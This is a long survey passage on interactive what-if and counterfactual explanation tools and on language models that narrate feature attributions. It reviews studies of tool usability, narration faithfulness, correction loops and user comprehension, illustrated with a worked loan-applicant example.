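Krause, Perer and Ng presented Prospector, an early tool for editing inputs, in 2016. Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues (2019) write in *The What-If Tool* that Prospector combined partial dependence plots with a view of a single case, where the user could change values and see the effect on the prediction. They add that it relied on the inputs being independent of one another.

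Google's open-source What-If Tool needs only a trained model and some sample data. The user picks a case, edits any of its values and runs the model again. The tool can also draw an individual conditional expectation curve, or ceteris paribus curve (Latin for "other things being equal"), by running the model at ten evenly spaced values between an input's lowest and highest in the data. For the refused applicant, the debt curve falls by 0.2 for every thousand of debt and crosses the threshold at 12.5 thousand.

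Ten evenly spaced points are enough to show a straight line but can miss a narrow spike. In the study by Kaur and colleagues, a data error made predictions jump at age 38. If ages ran from 20 to 80, the tool would test 33.3 and then 40, so the user would miss the spike unless they narrowed the range.

A single edit can also give the wrong impression. Wexler and colleagues examined a neural network that predicts whether a person earns at least $50,000. The network placed one person, who had a capital gain of $3,411, below that threshold. Raising the gain to $20,000 raised the high-income score from 0.336 to 0.991, which suggests that larger gains always help. But the most similar person in the high-income group had no capital gain. Plotting the score against capital gain showed that small gains lowered it compared with either large gains or none.

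The What-If Tool finds this "most similar person" among the cases the user has loaded. For numerical inputs, it divides each difference by the input's standard deviation and, by default, adds up the results. Because the match is a real case, its combination of values is usually possible, but in a small dataset even the nearest match may be very different.

### Three ways to reach an approval

The refused applicant, who has an income of 30, a debt of 14 and a score of −0.3, could reach the threshold by any of these changes:

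| Change | Income | Debt | Score | Total change, in thousands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt down 1.5 | 30 | 12.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Income up 3 | 33 | 14 | 0 | 3 |
| Income up 1.5 and debt down 0.75 | 31.5 | 13.25 | 0 | 2.25 |

An officer who edits one input at a time will find the first two changes but not the third. If she raises the income by 1.5, resets it and then cuts the debt by 0.75, she gets −0.15 both times. After two refusals, she might conclude that changes of this size don't help. The one-input curves also miss the third change. With the loan formula she could add the two effects in her head, but in many models one input alters the effect of another, so she would have to test combinations. Testing ten values of each input takes 1,000 cases for three inputs and ten billion for ten inputs.

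The debt change is the smallest in money, even though income had the largest attribution. But which change is smallest depends on the measure. Suppose incomes typically vary by 10 between applicants and debts by 4. Dividing each change by these amounts gives 0.38 for debt, 0.30 for income and 0.34 for the combination, so the income change becomes the smallest. The officer can't tell from either measure which change the applicant would find easiest.

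### Letting the system search

One solution is to offer several different changes and let the user choose. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, do this with a method called DiCE. Given a case $x$, a model $f$ and a desired prediction $y$, it looks for $k$ changed versions of the case, $c_1$ to $c_k$, that together minimise

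$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{yloss}(f(c_i),y)+\frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{dist}(c_i,x)-\lambda_2\,\text{diversity}(c_1,\dots,c_k)$$

The first term penalises versions that fail to reach the desired prediction and drops to zero once they pass the threshold by a set margin. The second penalises distance from the original case, and the third rewards versions that differ from each other. Mothilal and colleagues set $\lambda_1$ to 0.5 and $\lambda_2$ to 1.

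Diversity is the determinant of a matrix that records how similar each pair of versions is. For two versions a distance $d$ apart, it equals $1 - 1/(1+d)^2$, which is 0 if they are identical and approaches 1 as $d$ grows. The table applies this to three pairs of changes for the loan applicant. To keep the arithmetic simple, it measures distance as the total change in thousands, whereas DiCE divides each numerical change by the input's typical variation.

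| Pair of changes | Average distance from the original | Diversity | 0.5 × distance − diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt down 1.5; debt down 1.6 | 1.55 | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| Debt down 1.5; income up 3 | 2.25 | 0.97 | 0.16 |
| Debt down 1.5; income up 1.5 with debt down 0.75 | 1.88 | 0.91 | 0.03 |

The first term of the formula is almost the same for all three pairs because every change only just reaches the threshold. Lower totals are better, so the pair of nearly identical debt cuts ranks worst and the pair that includes the combined change ranks best.

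DiCE starts from random points and adjusts them for up to 5,000 steps, but it may still fail to find a counterfactual. In tests on four datasets, Mothilal and colleagues found that nearly all of its suggestions reversed the prediction. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) reports success rates of 96% to 100% on three datasets, but as low as 68% on hospital triage data. Newer methods try to improve the suggestions. *DiCE-Extended* (2025) adds a robustness requirement and reports more stable counterfactuals, though they took longer to generate for some models. *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) uses expert knowledge to choose counterfactuals.

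Mothilal and colleagues also estimated how much a person could learn from the suggestions. In place of a person, they used a simple program that gives each new case the same label as the nearest example it was given. It predicted the model's behaviour near the original case about as well as LIME did. They call this a best case because it assumes that people extrapolate rationally from examples, and they accept that it cannot replace experiments with people.

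DiCE lets users restrict the range of an input or stop it from changing. *GAM Coach* (Wang, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2023), a tool for people whom a model has turned down, offers more control. It works with generalised additive models, whose simple structure lets a solver find the exact plan that takes the least estimated effort. Users can rate how hard each input would be to change, set an acceptable range for it and limit how many inputs a plan may alter. The difficulty rating multiplies the estimated effort of a change by a factor from 0.1 for "very easy" to 10 for "very hard", and "impossible" rules the change out. Each round produces five plans.

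Suppose a loan applicant's options are scored for difficulty, with one point for every thousand of change in income or debt. If she marks debt as "hard", which doubles its points, then raising income, cutting debt and combining the two all score 3. If she marks it as "very hard", which multiplies its points by ten, cutting debt alone scores 15 and the combination scores 9, while raising income still scores 3.

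Ranges can matter even more. For example, overtime might add at most 1.5 to her income, and her savings might pay off at most 0.75 of her debt. Neither change is enough by itself, so the only plan left is to combine them. If she also asks for plans that change only one input, none remain.

Other tools present the results visually. ViCE, by Gomez and colleagues (2020), displays counterfactuals for the numerical inputs the user selects. DECE, by Cheng, Ming and Qu (2020), uses a search based on DiCE and lets users lock inputs or set ranges. It draws the original case and each counterfactual as lines across a row of axes, one per input, so the user can see where they differ. DECE also summarises counterfactuals for whole groups of people, a use that *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) highlights alongside explanations of single cases.

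The right limits on a counterfactual search depend on the user's purpose. In a scenario written by Cheng and colleagues, a developer checking a credit model locks the applicant's job, and every remaining counterfactual changes a man with good credit into a woman with bad credit. This is useless as advice, but it reveals that gender affects the model's predictions. An applicant would miss this because they would sensibly lock gender from the start.

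### Where what-if answers mislead

A what-if screen will usually accept combinations of values that never occur, and the model will score them. Mothilal and colleagues give the example of a suggestion to gain a higher degree while becoming younger, and propose a filter to remove such suggestions. In another DECE scenario, some counterfactuals have a blood pressure of 0, probably because of missing entries in the data. The prediction is still the model's true output, but it is a poor guide to how the model treats real patients. Users can exclude such cases by setting ranges if they recognise the values as impossible.

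Even a realistic edit can mislead if it leaves related inputs unchanged. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that GAM Coach treats inputs as independent, although using less of the available credit would probably also raise a person's credit score. Suppose the loan applicant could earn 3 more by taking a job across town, but would have to borrow 2 for a car. If she changes only her income, to 33, the what-if screen shows an approval. But the car loan would raise her debt to 16, and she would score 3.3 − 3.2 − 1.0 + 0.5 = −0.4, which is worse than before.

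People can also mistake a change in the model's output for an effect in the world. One of DiCE's counterfactuals for a higher income included getting married, probably because married people in the data tended to earn more. The loan applicant might borrow 1.5 from her brother to pay down the debt the bank can see. Her score would rise to 0, but she would owe as much as before and be no more likely to repay. *Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023) emphasises that DiCE and similar methods rely on a model trained on data. A counterfactual in Judea Pearl's sense requires a causal model, which represents how changing one thing affects others.

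Business tools make it tempting to treat a model's predictions as the effects of real changes. *Augmenting Decision Making via Interactive What-If Analysis* (Gathani, Hulsebos and colleagues, 2021) presents SystemD, which supports both manual edits and searches within limits. In its example, a 40% rise in the number of marketing emails that prospects open lifts the predicted share of closed deals from 41.9% to 43.2%. A search that can also adjust other activities reaches 90.5%, but this is a prediction for a pattern of activity that the company has not tried. Customers may also open more emails because they already intend to buy, in which case persuading others to open them would do little.

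Researchers can check some what-if answers against later events. *Should you make your decisions on a WhIM?* (Echterhoff, Sen and colleagues, 2023) presents the What-If Machine, which resamples past records instead of editing a model's inputs. To simulate less vandalism, for example, it draws fewer power cuts caused by vandals and recalculates the average outcome. When Echterhoff and colleagues recreated real changes between half-years, the average error ranged from 0.02 to 0.09. This is a useful check, but those changes were not experiments, so it doesn't show what would happen if a company deliberately caused them.

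Advice can also become outdated. DiCE assumes that the model stays the same, but a bank may retrain its model while the applicant is still paying off her debt. Suppose the new version subtracts 1.2 for a missed payment instead of 1.0. With her debt down to 12.5 as advised, she now scores −0.2, and the bank refuses her again. If she had cut her debt by 3, she would have scored 0.1 and been approved, so the smallest change also leaves the least margin for error. GAM Coach can issue a receipt that records the plan, the date and a fingerprint of the model, with the bank's digital signature. The applicant could then prove what advice she received, but this helps only if the bank agrees to honour old advice.

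Finally, users may test only cases that confirm what they already believe. Gathani and colleagues list this tendency among the obstacles to good data analysis. Suppose the officer thinks the model approves everyone with a clean payment record. She sets missed payments to zero for five applicants just below the threshold, and the model approves all five. She doesn't try an applicant with an income of 30, a debt of 18 and no missed payments, whom the model refuses with a score of −0.1. She could have discovered her error by asking the system to search for a refused applicant with a clean record.

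DECE supports this kind of search. In its diabetes scenario, a medical student supposes that the model classifies patients under 40 with low glucose as healthy, then narrows this rule three times after seeing counterexamples. She also notices that the model associates low blood pressure with future diabetes, reads that a complication of diabetes can lower blood pressure, and concludes that she has learned something about the disease. But a complication of existing diabetes doesn't explain why low blood pressure would predict future diabetes. Cheng and colleagues present the episode as a success, although the student has only found a medical story to fit the model's behaviour.

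### Evidence from demonstrations and small studies

The evaluations of these tools are mostly small and lack a comparison group:

| Tool | Participants | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| What-If Tool | A researcher, an engineer and a group of students, in separate case studies | Two software bugs and one unexpected influence on predictions |
| DECE | Three medical students, who each explored it for 20 minutes | All saw potential for doctors and patients to use it together; two worried about patients using it alone |
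| SystemD | Five employees of the company that built it, who watched demonstrations | All saw strong value in it; most needed help to understand its output |
| What-If Machine | 12 professionals at the developers' organisation | Nine began to form what-if questions of their own |
| GAM Coach | 41 crowd workers who pretended to be refused loan applicants | 33 chose plans that reflected their own preferences |

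The case studies of the What-If Tool are the most convincing, because users found faults they could confirm. One researcher saw a flat curve for an input that should have affected the predictions, and discovered a bug that had kept the input from reaching the model. An engineer noticed that one model's predictions were nearly always higher than another's, and traced this to code that had swapped the first and last measurements. Ordinary error figures had not revealed the problem, because the same code had prepared the test data. Students who had trained a model on records of police stops in Boston found that changing only the officer's identity could often reverse the model's prediction of whether the police would search someone.

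All of these users had technical skills. Wexler and colleagues had hoped to reach journalists and activists too, but found that people needed a trained model and a dataset to get started. More interactivity did not always help. When moving a threshold immediately rearranged the data on the screen, users found the constant changes confusing, so the designers removed that link.

The GAM Coach study has the most detailed record of what ordinary users do. Participants took an average of 8 minutes and 38 seconds to find a satisfactory plan. Their preferences differed widely, with the loan amount marked as very easy to change in six of the chosen plans and impossible to change in nine. This supports letting applicants set their own limits. The evidence that users prefer personalised plans is weaker. Personalised plans made up 80% of those chosen, but a typical participant saw about 15 plans, of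 which the last 10 were personalised, so random choice would have produced a share of about two thirds.

Participants also explored without being told to. Thirty-two of the 41 tried what-if edits, and about 60% of the inputs they edited were not part of the plans on the screen. Seven people reported strange suggestions, such as asking for a loan $13 larger to get it approved. Ordinary users can therefore notice odd behaviour in a model, at least when a survey asks them to report it, as they were here. But the study did not test whether they could tell which of the model's decisions were wrong.

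A successful demonstration shows that a tool can reveal something about a model to someone who looks in the right place, but not how often users would find a fault by themselves or think they see one in a sound model. To measure this, researchers could plant faults in some models, give half of the participants a what-if tool and the other half a static explanation with the same facts, and count false alarms as well as discoveries. The case studies can't provide these rates because they report the bugs that users found and leave out the sessions in which users found nothing. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues have compared how well people understand a model with interactive and static interfaces, and Liu, Lai and Tan have compared the decisions people make with each.

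The size of the change in a counterfactual may be what helps the loan officer most. If cutting the debt by 1.5 reverses the refusal, the case was a close call and probably deserves a second look. However, she could have learned this from the score of −0.3.

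## Language models that put explanations into words

Developers increasingly use large language models to write explanations of a model's decisions. A score and a table of attributions may be enough for a loan officer, but a refused applicant will probably want sentences. Although the text is easier to read than a table, the language model can introduce errors when writing it. Readers can't detect these errors from the prose alone, because false explanations are as fluent as true ones.

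### Where errors enter

How much can go wrong depends on the language model's job. In narration, another method computes the explanation and the language model only puts the result into words. SimXAI works this way, as does the language-model agent that He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju tested in their loan study. A free-form explainer also receives another method's output, but it answers any question the user asks about that output, even if the output doesn't contain the answer. In a self-explanation, the language model makes the prediction and then gives reasons for it, without using another method.

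A narrated explanation lacks model faithfulness if the attribution table misdescribes the predictive model, and it lacks narration faithfulness if the text misreports the table. Suppose the bank retrains its model so that a missed payment lowers the score by 1.2 points instead of 1.0, but the explanation software still uses the old weight. The applicant's missed payment now contributes −0.6, but the table shows −0.5. Text that reports −0.5 matches the table but misdescribes the model.

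In *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model*, Pan, Meng and Suk (2026) found that a language model can explain its estimates clearly and consistently even when they are wrong. They trained a small language model to estimate how much individual students would benefit from an intervention, and to explain each estimate. In a simulation where they knew the true benefits, they trained one version on those benefits and another on estimates from a realistic statistical method. The first version's estimates had a correlation above 0.9 with the true benefits. The second version reproduced the statistical method's errors, but its explanations were no worse.

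Audits of whether a narration is faithful to its table usually assume that the table is correct. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) states this assumption. These audits can't check a self-explanation, because there is no table to compare it with.

### Checking a text against its table

Suppose a language model receives the refused applicant's attributions and writes: "The missed payment counted most against her. Her income of 32 also lowered her score. Her debt of 14 raised it slightly, because it shows that other lenders trust her."

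To check the written explanation, a second language model extracts from it each feature's importance rank, sign (whether the feature raised or lowered the score) and value. An ordinary program then compares this list with the table.

| Feature | Rank in text | True rank | Sign in text | True sign | Value in text | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 1 | 3 | − | − | 1 | 1 |
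| Income | 2 | 1 | − | − | 32 | 30 |
| Debt | 3 | 2 | + | − | 14 | 14 |

The text gets two of the three signs and two of the three values right, but none of the three ranks. It misplaces only the missed payment, but moving that from third place to first pushes income and debt down one place each, so the audit counts three rank errors.

If the text had mentioned "her income" without a number, there would have been no value error. He and Martens count a missing value as correct, while *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) leaves it out of the calculation. Value accuracy would be 100% under either method, so vague writing has a slight advantage in these audits.

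They also don't check the reasons a text gives. Nothing in the table concerns other lenders' trust, so the language model invented that part. If it had written that debt lowered her score "because people with debts are careless with money", the audit would have passed the sentence. A text from He and Martens about a football match blames a team's 22 fouls on "poor discipline", although the attributions show only that the fouls lowered a player's chance of an award.

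Many generated texts will contain an error even if each claim is very likely to be right. A text that gives the sign and value of four features makes eight claims. If each claim is right 97% of the time and errors are independent, the whole text is right only about 78% of the time (0.97⁸).

Real errors tend to cluster in the same texts. In the texts He and Martens started from, which covered four features each, 90.0% of ranks, 95.8% of signs and 99.0% of values were correct. If errors were independent, about 53% of the texts would have none, but 69% had none. One reason is that a feature given the wrong rank almost always displaces another, so a text with one rank error usually has at least two.

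### Sending the text back for correction

He and Martens built a system that repeats this audit and has a narrator revise the text after each check. They took 20 cases from each of five datasets, on exam results, football awards, credit, diabetes and strokes, and computed SHAP attributions for a model trained on each. A DeepSeek model wrote the 100 starting texts. In the simplest design, the checker reports which feature has an error in its rank, sign or value, but not the correct answer, which the narrator can look up in the attribution table.

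With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as both narrator and checker, the number of faulty texts fell from 30 to 6 after one revision and to 3 after the second. Other designs add a critic that states each correction explicitly, or a style reviewer meant to make the text flow better. The table shows how many of the 100 texts still had errors after two revisions.

| Language model | Error report only | With explicit corrections | With corrections and a style reviewer |
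|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 8 | 25 |
| GPT-5 | 6 | 10 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 14 | 7 | 24 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 21 | 5 | 41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23 | 12 | 35 |

Claude and GPT-5 did best with the error report alone, while the other models needed explicit instructions. Those instructions could also prevent a correction. One text covered its four features in the correct order but introduced the least important with "most critically". The critic's instructions were to reorder the sentences and change nothing else. Since the sentences were already in order, the narrator left the text unchanged, including the misleading phrase.

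The style reviewer undid most of the benefit for every model. It suggested grouping similar features, which disrupted their ranking, or reversing a feature's stated influence to match common sense. The procedure may have caused part of the damage, because designs with a style reviewer put even correct texts through every revision, whereas the other designs stopped once a text passed. Still, the result suggests that tuning explanations for readability can introduce errors that developers will miss if they don't check the texts again afterwards.

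The fall from 30 faulty texts to 3 probably overstates how much the system improves the texts. He and Martens generated four sets of starting texts and used the worst set, which left more room for improvement. More importantly, the checker that guided the revisions also scored the result, so any error it missed counted as a success. He and Martens reviewed the texts that the checker still rejected, but not all those it accepted, because they expected missed errors to be rare.

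The checker also flagged some correct texts as faulty. Its results varied too, even at the setting meant to minimise random variation: Claude found 31 faulty texts on one reading of the starting set and 30 on another. When He and Martens allowed up to ten rounds, most models stopped improving after the second revision. For every model, texts still failed mainly because the checker had misread ambiguous wording. Further revision at that stage mostly makes the text easier for the checker to read, which can also help people. For example, one text said only that ball possession had "slightly" improved a player's odds, and the narrator added that it was the second most important factor.

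### Mistakes that sound right

Errors in narration are systematic. In one of the student cases that He and Martens examined, a lack of family support had raised the predicted chance of passing, but the narrator described it as a disadvantage, which is what most people would expect it to be.

Van den Bulck and colleagues looked for such errors in explanations of unfavourable decisions. They used 400 cases from credit, employment, school and law-school data, and had five language models explain each one from its three largest SHAP attributions. A model from another company extracted the claims, and a manual check of 100 texts found its extractions fully correct for 94. These are the average accuracies when the prompt included personal characteristics such as sex and age:

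| Language model | Values | Signs | Ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |

The small models copied numbers well but often got their meaning wrong. In 86% of all sign errors, a feature that had counted in the person's favour appeared as a reason for the decision against them. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements plausible falsehoods. The small models made this error with more than half of all favourable features, compared with 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

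The loan applicant could easily receive an incorrect explanation. If the table compared her with someone who earned 25, her income of 30 would have an attribution of +0.5, which counts in her favor. A language model that associates refusals with modest incomes may still list her income among the reasons against her.

Some models make up unfavourable factors when the attributions contain none. In a third of the school cases, the three largest attributions all favoured the student, which could happen because the researchers assigned remedial classes to anyone with a predicted failure risk above 10%. Two of the models then described strengths as weaknesses, and their explanations for students who had never failed a class described the students' records as showing past challenges. A better prompt might have explained the low threshold, which was the real reason for many of these decisions.

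Because the errors follow from particular values, they can affect some groups more than others. In the employment data, having one to five years of experience always counted in the employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases. Women were about twice as likely as men to have that much experience, so GPT-4o mini got the sign of the most important feature right for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. Young employees were also affected because of their work experience, and labelling them as older in the prompt made no difference to the accuracy for them.

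The study found 19 significant differences in faithfulness between groups or prompts, none of them in texts by Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1. But these two models' texts did differ between groups in other ways. Claude accounted for 17 of the 34 differences in which features the texts covered. When the prompt disclosed race, 38% of Claude's texts for non-white law-school applicants included a statement that race and gender had played no part, compared with 12% for white applicants. This statement left less room for the explanation within the 250-word limit. In the school data, GPT-4.1 wrote less positively about boys than girls when the prompt disclosed their sex. Only these two models, when given prompts that withheld personal characteristics, produced no significant differences between groups.

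Plausible falsehoods are especially harmful to someone trying to judge the model being explained. An odd attribution can be a clue to a fault in that model or its data, like the jump at age 38 that four of 11 data scientists noticed in the study by Kaur and colleagues. If a language model describes the expected effect instead of the odd one, it removes the clue and makes a faulty model look sensible.

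### Answering beyond the table

A free-form explainer can make all these mistakes and also misstate general facts. *Conversational Explanations* describes one called EMCEE, which discusses explanations of image classifiers with lay users. Its developers had only 60 real conversations of this kind, so they trained an open model, LLaVA-1.5, on conversations it generated itself. In each of several rounds, the model generated 2,000 conversations, a filter removed answers that seemed false, and the developers trained it on the rest.

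The filter was a small classifier trained on 1,500 true and false sentences about machine learning and explanation methods. It classified 79.5% of new sentences correctly. For example, it caught an answer claiming that Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of an image behind a prediction, has no limitations. Three people rated a sample of 30 answers from each system and judged 80% to 87% of EMCEE's correct, depending on the type of question, compared with 70% to 77% for the original LLaVA-1.5.

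The filter can recognise a false sentence about how SHAP works, but it was not designed to detect whether an answer misreports the explanation on the screen. If the loan officer asked what counted most against the applicant and EMCEE answered "her missed payment", the filter could miss the error, because the answer contradicts the table but says nothing false about machine learning.

Its developers then tested the system with 60 people, who had to pick the most accurate of three image classifiers by comparing explanations of the same images. They did this before and after a session in which they talked to EMCEE, talked to the original model or read on their own. These are averages over four explanation methods:

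| Session | Correct choices before | Correct choices after | Change in trust (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMCEE | 46% | 67% | +0.88 |
| Original LLaVA-1.5 | 46% | 54% | +0.30 |
| Reading alone | 45% | 47% | +0.03 |

The more accurate system helped people more, which suggests they learned from its answers. But each combination of session and explanation method had only five participants, and the researchers chose images on which the better classifiers had visibly more sensible explanations. Participants also did not have to decide whether a particular prediction was right. Trust rose somewhat even among those who talked to the original model, although raters found errors in about a quarter of its sampled answers.

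### What readers do with the text

These texts can affect decisions whether or not they are accurate. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) gave 320 people GPT-4o's predictions about whether someone had a high income or would pass a course. One group saw only the predictions. The others also saw GPT-4o's explanations, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. GPT-4o explained its own predictions in fixed text, so the experiment did not test dialogue or attributions put into words.

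Decision accuracy did not differ detectably between the groups. People followed the predictions significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none, and there was a similar but weaker trend for persuasive explanations. Extremely persuasive explanations did not raise reliance further, perhaps because people found them unconvincing. This would fit the earlier suggestion that users who notice persuasion may resist it.

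In an unplanned analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. Suppose a loan officer gets advice on 20 applications, and 14 of the recommendations are right and 6 are wrong. Without explanations, she follows 12 of the right ones and 3 of the wrong ones. With explanations, she follows 13 of the right ones and 4 of the wrong ones. She makes 15 correct decisions both times, but the gap between the percentage of right advice she follows and the percentage of wrong advice she follows shrinks from 36 points to 26.

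A January 2026 study of self-explanations had a similar result. The average confidence of its 28 participants rose from 3.21 to 4.38, while their accuracy rose only from 0.614 to 0.634. The small gain in accuracy does little to justify such a large rise in confidence, though the average doesn't show whether people also became surer of their wrong decisions.

However, research published in February 2026 found that self-explanations help predict how a model will behave. This is compatible with the other results. If GPT-4o predicts that a student will pass and gives her eight hours of study a week as the reason, a reader may correctly infer that it would be less likely to predict a pass for someone who studies for one hour, but the reader still doesn't know whether eight hours is enough to pass.

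Putting attributions into words may have a similar effect. Marusich and colleagues cite earlier work by Martens and colleagues in which people understood a model's reasoning much better with SHAP narratives than with raw SHAP output, but the narratives did not change how often they agreed with the model's decisions.

### Keeping the text tied to the numbers

The safest way to avoid narration errors is to use a template, such as "Compared with the average applicant, her [feature] lowered her score by [number]." Ordinary code chooses the features and fills the gaps, so a language model can't change a sign or value to match what people expect. A template may be all an applicant needs to understand a loan refusal based on three inputs. But templates are inflexible, and the text gets dull and hard to follow when there are many features.

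Pan and colleagues allow a language model to write more freely, within strict limits. Each training text had to explain the estimate as the sum of an average, a contribution from each feature mentioned and a remainder for everything else. It had to mention the largest contributions, up to five, until these covered 90% of the total. In the loan case, income and debt account for only 1.8 of the 2.3 points, or 78%, so a text that left out the missed payment would break this rule.

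The writer could make general statements about a feature only with phrases taken from the fitted statistical model, such as one linking lower socioeconomic status to larger benefits. Given a similar list of phrases, the bank's language model could write that more debt goes with a lower score, but not that debt is a sign of other lenders' trust.

A program then checked that the figures added up and that every number in the text came from the sum. On real school data, 98.8% of the trained model's explanations passed, and none contained an invented figure. The program also has to match each number to its feature, because a text that wrongly gave the applicant's debt −0.5 and her missed payment −0.8 would still total −2.3. The trained model writes the sum as well as the prose, so an explanation can pass even when the sum is wrong. Pan and colleagues found that the model repeated errors from its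 training figures in confident prose.

Narrated attributions are worth checking against the attribution table because the comparison is easy to automate. The evidence supports using a separate language model to extract the claims, so that the narrator and checker are less likely to make the same mistakes, and falling back on a template when a text keeps failing the check. A checker is most useful to a bank that uses a small model to keep its applicants' data in-house, because small models often reversed the signs of attributions.

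Showing the source numbers beside the text would let readers check it. The loan officer could compare three sentences with three attributions in a few seconds and notice that the applicant's debt had a minus sign. An applicant might miss it. In the survey by Kaur and colleagues, even most people with machine-learning experience could not explain what the numbers on such a chart meant. Neither He and Martens nor Van den Bulck and colleagues tested whether readers notice a mismatch, so designers shouldn't rely on readers' checks as the only safeguard.

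A language model's explanation of its own prediction has no source numbers to check it against, so its claims need to be tested on the model. If GPT-4o attributes a predicted fail to a student's absences, the user can set the absences to zero and ask for a new prediction. If the prediction stays the same, absences alone did not decide it, and the explanation at least overstated their role.

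## Experiments on whether interaction improves understanding of the model

A user who can set a student's absences to zero and ask for a new prediction should understand the model better than someone who only reads about it. Four controlled experiments have tested claims like this with comprehension questions. The questions measured whether people understood the model or its explanations, not whether they could tell when the model was wrong. People who interacted scored higher in all four experiments, but in most of them they also received more information or spent longer on the task.

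### Changing the inputs and watching the output

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested an interface similar to a what-if screen in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*. (This is not the Cheng who built DECE.) They trained a linear model to sort applicants for a master's programme into four categories, from strong reject to strong accept, using 15 attributes such as grades and test scores. People with the interactive interface could change any attribute and see the resulting decision, while those with the static one could only browse a fixed set of applicants. Half of the interfaces of each type also had a bar chart showing how the weighted attributes added up to the decision. A control group saw only a list of the attributes.

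The 199 participants, all crowd workers, answered 12 questions about the model. These averages come from the paper's regression results:

| Interface | Correct answers (of 12) | Self-rated understanding (1–7) | Trust (1–7) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of attributes only | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| Static | 5.2 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 5.9 |
| Static with chart | 6.0 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 7.5 |
| Interactive | 6.9 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 10.0 |
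| Interactive with chart | 7.5 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 11.9 |

Compared with static explanations, interactive ones added 1.8 correct answers without the chart and 1.5 with it, and took about four minutes longer. The paper reports larger differences of 2.06 answers and 4.75 minutes. Its coefficients are consistent with each other only if the analysis counted the control group as static, which makes static explanations look worse than they were. The smaller gain in correct answers is still very unlikely to be due to chance.

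Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*, object that Cheng and colleagues did not measure participants' prior intuition. Most people would guess that better grades help an applicant, with or without an explanation. This is a less serious problem than it would be in a study with only one group, because Cheng and colleagues assigned people to interfaces at random, so good guessers should have ended up in every group. The control group's 4.6 correct answers give a rough estimate of how many questions people can answer by guessing. The test also included three questions that common sense could not answer, because they were about attributes whose names were hidden.

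A bigger concern is that participants seem to have had the interface open during the quiz, since the paper describes the recorded time as time spent using it for the quiz questions. If so, someone with the interactive version could have entered an applicant's details and read off the decision. Looking up decisions this way would be useful to a loan officer, but a quiz taken with the interface closed would better show what participants had learned.

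Trust did not differ detectably between the five groups, even though comprehension did. Some participants said they were uneasy about a machine making admissions decisions at all, and knowing how it worked gave them no reason to change their minds. People with more technical experience rated their own understanding higher but did not score higher on the quiz.

### Choosing which questions to ask

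An interactive interface may help simply because it contains more information. Mindlin and colleagues controlled for this by giving a static group and an interactive group the same attributions, counterfactuals, anchors, ceteris paribus curves and summary of how each input varied in the data. The model was a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, and it predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. The static group read all the explanations in one report. The interactive group picked questions from a menu, and the answers appeared one by one in a chat window.

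Participants first predicted the model's output for several people without help. In the learning phase, they predicted an output, saw the model's actual output with the explanations, and then tried a slightly altered version of the same case. Finally, they predicted the model's output for the original people again without help, as a test of simulatability.

The interactive group did better on it (p = 0.004). The paper compares ranks and doesn't report a difference in accuracy, but the test statistic implies that a randomly chosen member of the interactive group had about a 65% chance of outscoring a randomly chosen member of the static group, where 50% would mean no difference. In the static group, people who did well on the first test also tended to do well on the last (a correlation of 0.43), and many did not change their predictions at all. They may have read the report without revising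 their first impressions.

The two groups did not differ detectably in how well they felt they understood the model or how confident they were in their final predictions, whereas an illusion of understanding should have raised both in the interactive group. More puzzlingly, the groups also did about equally well on the altered cases in the learning phase, where any benefit should have appeared immediately. Those cases closely resembled the ones participants had just seen, so they may have been easy for everyone, and interaction may have helped people remember what they learned.

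The exclusions make the result less certain. Mindlin and colleagues recruited 200 people but analysed only 107, 54 in the static group and 53 in the interactive group. They dropped people who did not finish, failed the attention checks or finished suspiciously fast. They also dropped anyone who justified a final prediction by referring to "work-life balance", a made-up attribute with random values that the explanations always ranked as least important.

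That last rule is risky because a person who thinks a random attribute matters may have been inattentive or may have misunderstood the explanations, and the experiment should count misunderstandings. The groups' nearly equal sizes don't rule out a bias. If ten people in the static group were excluded because they misread the report and cited work-life balance, while ten in the interactive group got bored and quit, the groups would stay the same size. But the static group would have lost its weakest learners and the interactive group its least patient members. The bias could favour either group, so it would help to see the result for everyone who finished.

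Mindlin and colleagues also compared 15 interactive participants who improved a lot with 15 who did not improve. The good learners typically began by asking which attributes mattered most, then looked at how changing individual attributes would affect the prediction. The others more often went straight to single attributes and asked fewer questions before moving on. In the loan case, a good learner would first find out that income and debt counted most against the applicant, then see from those two curves that the score reaches the threshold at an income of 33 or a debt of 12.5.

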